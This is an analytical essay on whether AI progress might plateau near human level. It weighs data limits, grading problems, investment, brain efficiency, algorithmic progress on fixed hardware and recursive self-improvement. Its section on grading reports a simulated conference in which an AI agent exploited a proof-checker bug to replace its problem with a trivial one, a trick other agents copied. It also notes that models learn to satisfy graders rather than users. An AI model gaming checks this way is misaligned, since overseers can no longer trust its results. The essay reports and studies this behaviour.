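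The essay puts AI's probable upper limit at "a very very intelligent human being" who remembers everything people know. Nobody is an expert in medicine, law, chemistry and every programming language at once, and a system with all that expertise could spot connections that no specialist would. So even if the argument is right, AI would level off well above the ability of a typical person.

Training on human text also ties a model to human ability less firmly than it might seem, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. A model given the product must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying them. Similarly, researchers get the results in a laboratory report by running an experiment, but a model can predict them only if it has learned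 enough about the subject to work them out without the experiment. Models may never get very good at such predictions, but the task of predicting text does not itself limit them to the writer's level of ability.

Developers can also get data from elsewhere. A model can use extra computation to improve its answers, and developers can then train the next model on the improved ones. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models level off or even get worse when they are repeatedly trained on their own output without this improvement.

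DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017, without studying any human games. It played against itself, and before each move it searched through many possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its first guess. Training then brought its first guesses closer to the moves the search had found. Better guesses improved later searches, and AlphaZero became far stronger than the best human players. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers later found chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have and taught them to four top grandmasters.

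The essay addresses this reply. A computer can simulate Go or chess exactly, so a program trains on the same game it will later play. Nobody can simulate the real world that exactly, and any simulation of it is only as good as the assumptions people put into it. This objection is sound, but it makes the claim much narrower, because the data limit now applies only where a system can't easily get accurate feedback.

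Developers already depend less on human text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to use more computing power than text prediction. Some new knowledge will still have to come from experiments, which take time. One commenter on the essay pointed out that humanity got from identifying plants to quantum physics in small steps over many generations, by gathering new observations and testing ideas. If AI has to do the same, its progress may be slow, but that is no reason to expect it to stop at the current human level.

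Another approach is to look for the limit in test scores. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) asks whether language models resemble a dog that can catch a frisbee but will never learn general relativity. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and the curve flattens near 95 percent. But scores on any exam have to flatten by 100 percent, however able the candidate is. The paper also treats a score of 90 percent as a stand-in for AGI, which the curve reaches at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

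### Borrowed concepts

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper version of this problem called the abstraction barrier, proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force and causality from raw experience, then put them into words and equations. An AI system gets the words and equations ready-made. It can recombine them faster than any person and remember far more of them. But Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because someone who experiences the world has to connect the symbols to it. If he is right, AI would improve quickly while it mastered what people had already worked out, then level off for lack of new basic concepts.

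The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about that, but no person alive in 1650 could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, many scientists and many new measurements. A fairer test would compare the model with mathematicians of the time on the next step, such as inventing calculus. If the model failed where a few people succeeded, that would be evidence of a barrier near human level.

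Nobody can run the original experiment, because far too little text survives from before Newton. Researchers have built small models with later cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* describes one with 13 billion adjustable numbers and a cutoff of 1930, and repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? A list of such models in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) contains none larger than talkie. One of them, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers and, going by its file name, learned from 22 billion word fragments. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per adjustable number per fragment, which gives

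6 × 3.3 × 10⁹ × 22 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about a millionth of Grok 4's training run. A model this small would probably struggle with relativity even if it had modern textbooks, so its failure wouldn't tell us much about the barrier.

Lerchner's argument was also mainly about something else. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), its target is the idea that language models or a future AGI could be conscious. One can agree that a machine has no experiences and still think it can form useful concepts. To get a limit on ability out of the argument, one has to add that new concepts require experience, and AlphaZero's chess concepts count against that. (A defender could reply that people had already given AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules.)

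Tom Zahavy similarly argues, according to Balani and Panda's *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), that language models can generalise from examples and draw conclusions from premises, but can't come up with a new premise that explains something puzzling. Einstein did this by imagining what a person would feel in a falling lift, but a language model has no bodily experience to draw on.

Balani and Panda doubt that a body is necessary, citing Max Planck as an example. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies a single unit takes more energy than heat can normally supply, so the total stays finite. Planck reached this result by changing a mathematical assumption and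 didn't need to imagine any bodily experience.

They then propose a different barrier. They argue that Planck gave up the old rule because the consequences of keeping it had become too serious, and that a language model whose internal numbers no longer change faces no such consequences for being wrong, whatever its size. They point to results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent as problems got harder while its apparent uncertainty hardly changed. That is a weakness, but it doesn't show that a machine must suffer for its errors before it can replace a premise. Training also changes a model's internal numbers in response to its errors. And Planck already had a formula that fitted the measured spectrum and was looking for a way to justify it, which seems much closer to ordinary problem-solving than to sudden inspiration.

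Recent models can at least learn unfamiliar rules by trial and error. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched and surpassed human efficiency by ARC Prize's measure. People designed those games, so the rules may be built from ideas already in the model's training data. The abstraction barrier is still possible, and it would limit what any single system could discover, though Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems could go further.

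### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI solved several problems that had defeated the best human specialists for decades, which it could not have done if learning from people kept it near human level in everything. Genewein and colleagues list a proof by OpenAI's systems that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

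In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned on 21 November that a proof had come from Anthropic's model Claude, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture, from the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly even for large tables, but the proofs show that no method based on addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent.

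Someone who believes in the abstraction barrier could say, perhaps correctly, that these proofs come from recombining existing concepts with superhuman speed and patience. But if recombining concepts is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the barrier in mathematics is well above human level.

Mathematics is unusual, though, because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. A proof checker can identify the correct proofs, about five on average, and the developer can use them to train the next version.

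Now suppose the system writes 5,000 business plans, of which five are excellent. The judge approves 90 percent of the excellent plans and 5 percent of the others. That means it approves four or five excellent plans and about 250 others, so fewer than one approved plan in fifty is excellent. A developer who trains on the approved plans mostly teaches the system to get past the judge. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about progress in business strategy, politics or choosing research questions, where checking is slow or depends on opinion.

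### Grading work that is better than the grader's

To train a system by reward, a developer has it produce several answers, grades them, and adjusts it to make the better-graded kinds more likely. If the graders can't tell a good answer from an excellent one, training won't favor the excellent one. If they prefer answers that only look excellent, the system learns to produce those. Either way, real improvement could stop around the graders' level, which could be near human level because the graders are people or models trained to judge like people.

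The best-supported reason is what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. They warn that AI progress could stall or degenerate without good enough grading. They describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. So even in mathematics a system may learn to exploit flaws in the checker, although people can fix a bug once they find it. Mowshowitz sees something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but often misjudges what the user wanted.

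*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research that nobody can check automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers would agree about which proposal in a pair is better an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

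Models that were at the frontier on other tests, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance on TASTE, which tests whether a model can tell which safety proposal experts would prefer. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it, at a time when AI was proving famous conjectures.

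With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5's 60 percent is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the lower scores of newer models may be partly chance. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to explain by chance. But Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

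The test is also a small example of the evaluation problem, because it can't recognise judgement better than the researchers' own. If their labels were right 80 percent of the time, a perfect judge would score only 80 percent. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, and a developer who trained models on such labels would be training them out of that better judgement.

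*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in models' research ideas. The study compared AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to do, and expert reviewers rated the proposals that matched no human work as weaker directions, not missed opportunities. Newer models didn't close the gap. The gap is an average, though, and in one comparison reviewers rated a real 2026 paper below two AI proposals and guessed that an AI had written the paper.

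AI's research judgement looks much better where the results are easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score and 40 hours on one H100 chip. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. If an expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed ten, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

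Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick numerical feedback and are easy to check, and on these AI was better than experts at choosing experiments. In *TASTE*, where the only standard was what other experts think, AI was worse than experts. This difference is close to what the evaluation problem predicts, but the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because the two studies didn't test the same models or quite the same skill.

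Ordinary office work also tends to lack a quick, reliable score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

But graders don't have to be as good as the people they grade. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without being able to invent it, and an investor can see that a company made money. Science has gone far beyond what its examiners knew in 1700 because experiments eventually showed who was right. AI could improve the same way, but slowly, since a drug trial or a change in school policy may take years to give one result. AI can also help people check its work. Genewein and colleagues recommend this but say nobody has solved the problem for general ability above human level.

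The evaluation problem is therefore a good reason to expect AI to stay near or below human level in some fields long after it has passed people in others. If those fields make up most of the work people do, AI's average ability could stay near human level for years. But the evaluation problem doesn't determine the exact level. *TASTE* and Hong's trial both found that AI performed worse than the professionals, and a shortage of good feedback could just as easily keep it there.

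### When investors lose interest

Companies buy AI mostly to do work that they would otherwise pay people to do. Once a system can do a job as well as an employee, a better one may be worth little more. An accounting firm, for example, needs its accounts to be right and has no use for intelligence beyond that. If most customers feel this way, investors will stop paying for larger training runs soon after AI reaches human level. The ceiling and the human requirement would then have a strong positive correlation, which makes a plateau near human level more likely.

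Signs of such satisfaction have already appeared. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2, let alone a later version. Mowshowitz thinks most people now feel they have enough artificial intelligence and would rather have some "artificial wisdom".

But Kan and colleagues also list fields where better models are most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science and financial trading. In several of these, matching human ability isn't enough. A trading firm makes money by outperforming other firms, and a company defending its network needs to find the weak points before an attacker with a newer model does. These buyers may be few, but they are rich, and some are governments.

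Investment is also unlikely to run out just as AI reaches human level. Wages are roughly half of world output, or more than $50 trillion a year. If AI companies earned even 5 percent of that for doing human jobs, they would take in over $2.5 trillion a year, more than twice the industry's capital spending in 2026. Reaching human level would therefore probably give them more to invest. Investors are more likely to lose patience if AI stays somewhat below human level and companies never earn that income.

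Weak demand would therefore mostly slow the growth of computing power. Developers would keep what they had learned, and if better methods later made a more capable system cheap to build, someone would probably build it. Governments could also impose a ceiling by law or agreement, but they could set it above or below human level.

### Whether the brain is already as good as it gets

The last possible reason is that evolution may have already made the human brain close to the most efficient computer that physics allows. Evolution has been improving nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and animals with wasteful brains need more food. If the brain is near that limit, engineers may struggle to build anything much better.

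Landauer's limit gives a rough way to check this. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's best guess implies, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 35 times less than an H100. But if each operation erases 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the brain uses nearly 7,000 times that. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it uses about 70 times the limit. To reach the limit, the brain would have to do several thousand times more computing than Carlsmith's best guess.

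Even if the human brain were perfectly efficient, that would limit only what a machine can do with a given amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 1-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. People also differ greatly in ability even though their brains use about the same power, so a typical person can't be at the limit of what 20 watts allows.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, whose author has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the brain's efficiency. It argues that because a brain runs on very little power while AI companies fill server farms, "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains" for machines, mostly in training. It adds that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would make those gains harder to copy. If engineers can't copy them, human-level AI will stay expensive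 and may arrive late or not at all, but the expense wouldn't necessarily make AI stop at human level.

### How much a cap would change the odds

| Possible cause | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Shortage of human text | The speed of progress, mainly where new data must come from experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | What any one system can discover |
| Weak grading | Fields where nobody can check results quickly and reliably |
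| Falling demand | The growth of spending, and so the speed of progress |
| Efficiency of the brain | How much a machine can do with a given amount of energy |

Only the abstraction barrier would cap a system's ability across the board, and it is also the candidate with the least direct evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q to some general cap that holds AI near human level when hardware would allow more. With a spread of 2.5 orders of magnitude, a centre of zero and a band of half an order of magnitude on either side, hardware alone stops AI inside the band 16 percent of the time and above it 42 percent of the time. The cap brings those higher outcomes down into the band, so the chance of a plateau near human level becomes

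16% + q × 42%.

The result is about 24 percent if q is 20 percent, and 37 percent if q is 50 percent. Even a forecaster who was certain of the cap would get only 58 percent, because in the remaining cases computing power runs out before AI reaches human level.

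## What can keep improving after hardware stops

The headroom ratio applies only to the date when computing power stops growing. After that, the ceiling stays fixed, but the human requirement can keep falling because researchers can still look for methods that need less computation. Developers would also still have all their chips and could run many copies of the AI systems they had already built. AI that was below human level when computing power stopped growing might pass it a few years later on the same machines.

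### Growth without new chips

When Genewein and colleagues multiply their yearly growth rates for chips, spending and algorithms, they find that effective compute grows each year by a factor of

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to ten. If investors stop raising their spending, the 2.5 drops out and leaves 4.5, which they round down to four. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

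If chips stop improving too, only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms is left. The job would then cost about $1.4 million after six years and $17,000 after ten. That is a much slower decline, but the cost would still fall 59,000-fold over the ten years.

If software efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to match a human falls by an order of magnitude in about 2.1 years (log 10/log 3). A near-human band of ±0.5 orders of magnitude is one order of magnitude wide, so software alone could move AI from the bottom of the band to the top in about two years. For AI to stay within the band, software research would have to slow a great deal, as well as hardware.

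Nobody knows the rate very precisely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the published model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of them. They then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 44-fold reduction over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But the largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4, so the study would not detect improvements that help only at large scale.

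Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much faster fall, 16- to 60-fold a year, by tracking the least training compute any model has yet used to reach a given level of ability. This measures how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. They may do so partly by training on the leader's output, which wouldn't help them get past the leader.

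| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain after five years on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.9-fold | 24-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | about 100-fold |
| Genewein and colleagues, main estimate | 3-fold | 240-fold |
| Genewein and colleagues, higher estimate for modern models | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, catching up only | 16- to 60-fold | 1 million- to 780 million-fold |

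Even without the last row, the five-year gains differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude. They also depend on the pace holding after the freeze, but every one of these rates comes from years when hardware was growing.

Prices have fallen faster than most of these estimates suggest. According to Genewein and colleagues, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen 13-fold a year on average since 2023. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 3.2-fold a year for a mathematics competition and another of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

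Better chips account for 1.5-fold of the 13-fold fall in price, and that part would end if hardware stopped improving. The remaining fall is about 8.7-fold, and part of it comes from suppliers cutting their prices to compete, which they can't do forever. Reaching an old score more cheaply also doesn't guarantee a higher one.

Home computers come closer to a test of progress on fixed hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the best models anywhere. So a home computer can do things this year that needed a data centre last year. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and after a general hardware freeze there would be no larger machines to produce that output.

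### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures software and hardware together more directly, by showing how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. The loss on each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece, based on the text before it. If that probability was one in four, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own private code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce as models improve.

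In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks there is a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The company could then quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain much of the jump. Nine months at the new rate reduces the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress plus nine months of ordinary progress would account for about half of that reduction. But the old rate includes the years when OpenAI was stuck, so it probably understates normal progress, and the true share could be larger. If gw is right, the recent pace is a poor guide to how fast software would improve without new chips.

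The speed-up also doesn't appear in indexes that combine many test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

Pretraining loss leaves out a large part of software progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good work. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

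Kaplan was responding to a proposal that companies agree not to push loss below certain limits until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, expects companies to work around such an agreed ceiling much as they might work around a shortage of chips. According to Lorica's summary of the concern, they would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods.

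Those methods can also need a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began rising faster when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer that uses ten times as much computation on each answer can produce only a tenth as many answers.

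### Acceleration at Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up its own development, software might keep improving at its current pace without more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. Its staff saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

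In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later suggested that reasoning training, rather than AI assistance, may be the main reason Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

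If hardware stops improving, the difference matters a great deal, because a new training method gives a gain once, while an AI that can do useful research can help find further methods. METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't, so its view deserves some extra weight, but readers can't check how much.

Neither explanation separates software from hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration. But each year researchers had more chips to use in finding those efficiencies.

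### When software research feeds on itself

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the software research. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the work goes twice as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the one before. If it takes d times as much work, it takes d/2 times as long.

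| Extra difficulty, d | Time for the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress speeds up |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is steady |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 41 | Progress slows down |

Progress speeds up only if each doubling increases the speed of research by more than the next doubling increases in difficulty. When d is 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months in total. That is impossible, so something has to raise d before then. When d is 3, progress keeps slowing, but developers still get three doublings in under five years. That is an eightfold gain, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, which is nearly enough to cross a near-human band of ±0.5. AI can therefore pass human level even when the feedback loop is much too weak to cause an explosion.

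Cunningham and colleagues express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. They add two effects of higher efficiency on the flow of new improvements:

E = a + b × c.

Here a is the direct effect, including the growing difficulty of research, b is the effect of AI's capability on research, and c is the effect of efficiency on that capability. With no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips, progress speeds up if E is above 1 and slows if E is below 1. In the example, b × c is 1 and a is 1 − log₂ d, so E is about 1.4 when d is 1.5 and 0.4 when d is 3.

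Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how close AI is to sustaining this loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a factor of 2.4, while 15 percent would give 4.0. The estimate relies partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain has been rising, so they still don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

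### How hard the next doubling is

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who have modelled this loop, expect that software can improve a great deal before it reaches a limit. They argue that the first AI able to take over AI research will probably have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a person's brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood, training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much. Training efficiency could therefore double about ten times before it matched human learning, although a baby's brain also starts with what evolution has built into it.

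MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and the use of tools, are worth a further threefold gain a year. Combined with the threefold gain from training algorithms, that makes ninefold a year without any growth in hardware. But many of the techniques applied after pretraining work by using more computation for each answer, so some of the ninefold gain would disappear if chips were scarce.

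AI can already do some of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because writing code is only part of research.

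The main reason for doubt, given by Thorstad, is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chipmakers' research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so they kept Moore's Law going only by putting in far more labour and money.

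The chip example is less discouraging than it looks. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period. If the work per doubling rose 18-fold, each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). In the simple loop above, d would be 1.14, far below the threshold of 2. Chip progress still didn't run away, because better chips couldn't design their successors and the industry had to hire more people.

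Nobody knows whether AI software gets harder to improve at a similar rate, and drug research got harder much faster. Thorstad is also right that a forecaster who expects growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude needs strong evidence for every stage. A low d at the start is evidence only about that stage.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15/9). Such a large disagreement within one model is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could well be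 the next to do so.

A hardware freeze would hurt the loop most directly by limiting experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose research output is the square root of thinking multiplied by chip time. Doubling the thinking on a fixed set of chips then raises output only 1.41-fold, and progress speeds up only if d is below 1.41. If thinking can't replace chip time at all, more AI researchers would add nothing once every chip was busy.

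In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress depends on growth in compute, so AI's time horizon would stop growing once compute did. That is probably too pessimistic, because a better researcher can learn more from each experiment, as Opus 5.5 did on Jaffe and Sherburn's research problems. But those problems were small and easy to measure. Testing an idea for the largest models may take a very large run, and good judgement can only reduce the number of such runs.

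### When hardware holds software back

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026), combines a feedback loop with a limit on hardware. The outcome depends on a "reproduction number", which is the extra research productivity that a small gain in AI creates, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

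In this model, nothing special happens at human level. The reproduction number can pass 1 well before AI reaches that level, or never pass it. It eventually falls below 1 as researchers exhaust a given approach to AI, but a new approach can start another burst of progress. AI takes 72 years to get from human level to far above it with no feedback, and less than six months with strong feedback. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different cases, so these figures are not forecasts.

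Burtsev then adds "physical headroom", the headroom ratio on the date when software would be good enough for human-level AI. In the example, going from human level to far above it takes 100 times more compute, and the available compute grows about 28 percent a year. With software alone, this would take 11.8 years, during which compute would grow about 19-fold.

- With a headroom of 8, compute reaches about 154 times the human requirement in that time, so hardware never gets in the way.
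- With a headroom of 2, it reaches only 39 times the requirement. AI has to wait nearly four more years for the rest.
- With a headroom of 0.75, AI reaches human level about a year late and the higher level almost eight years late.

If compute stopped growing at the start of the journey, AI would not complete it in any of these cases, because that requires a headroom of 100 and the largest here is 8. On Burtsev's scale of ability, AI would stop 45 percent of the way with a headroom of 8, 15 percent of the way with a headroom of 2, and slightly below human level with a headroom of 0.75.

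That seems to restore the hardware ceiling only because the example fixes the compute that each level of ability requires. If better algorithms cut that requirement threefold a year, they would make up the missing factor of 12.5 in the first case in 2.3 years, and the missing factor of 133 in the last in about 4.5. So AI's final level depends on whether software can keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which is the question that the arguments about d and experiments concern.

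### Copies and speed

Even if software also stopped improving, a developer could do much more with human-level AI than build one artificial person. Once training ends, the developer can use the same cluster for other work.

Take a cluster that performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of Grok 4's training run. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster does 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If a human-level system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, the number of copies it could run at human speed is

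5.8 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹⁵ ≈ 58,000.

The cluster can run 5,800 copies if the system needs ten times as much computation, or 580,000 if it needs a tenth as much. Here, a tenfold error changes only the number of copies, from about the staff of a large company to the population of a city. The same error could change a forecast of whether AI stops below or above human level.

Memory could limit the number of copies more than speed does. The cluster has the speed of about 58,000 H100 chips, and a brain's memory might fill the memory of 1,250 chips. If every copy needed that much memory to itself, the cluster could hold only about 46. But copies of today's models can share one stored set of weights, and each adds only the temporary data for its current task. A system that kept learning from its own experience might need much more separate memory for each copy.

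Each copy can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so in a year 58,000 copies would put in as many hours as 243,000 full-time employees. The developer could also run 580 copies at 100 times human speed. Each would do a year's thinking in under four days, if the chips could pass results along quickly enough. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could run 14 million copies at human speed after five years.

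A computer can copy a trained AI system together with everything it has learned. People can't be copied this way, and training a new scientist takes decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of total human research effort at less than 5 percent a year. Genewein and colleagues list copying among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, along with faster thinking, larger working memory and the ability to share what one copy has learned with all the others.

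This is largely why they think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely if collectives of AI systems are counted. In their view, millions of human-level systems running orders of magnitude faster than people would be far more capable than one such system, even if no copy ever became smarter. By their high standard, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time.

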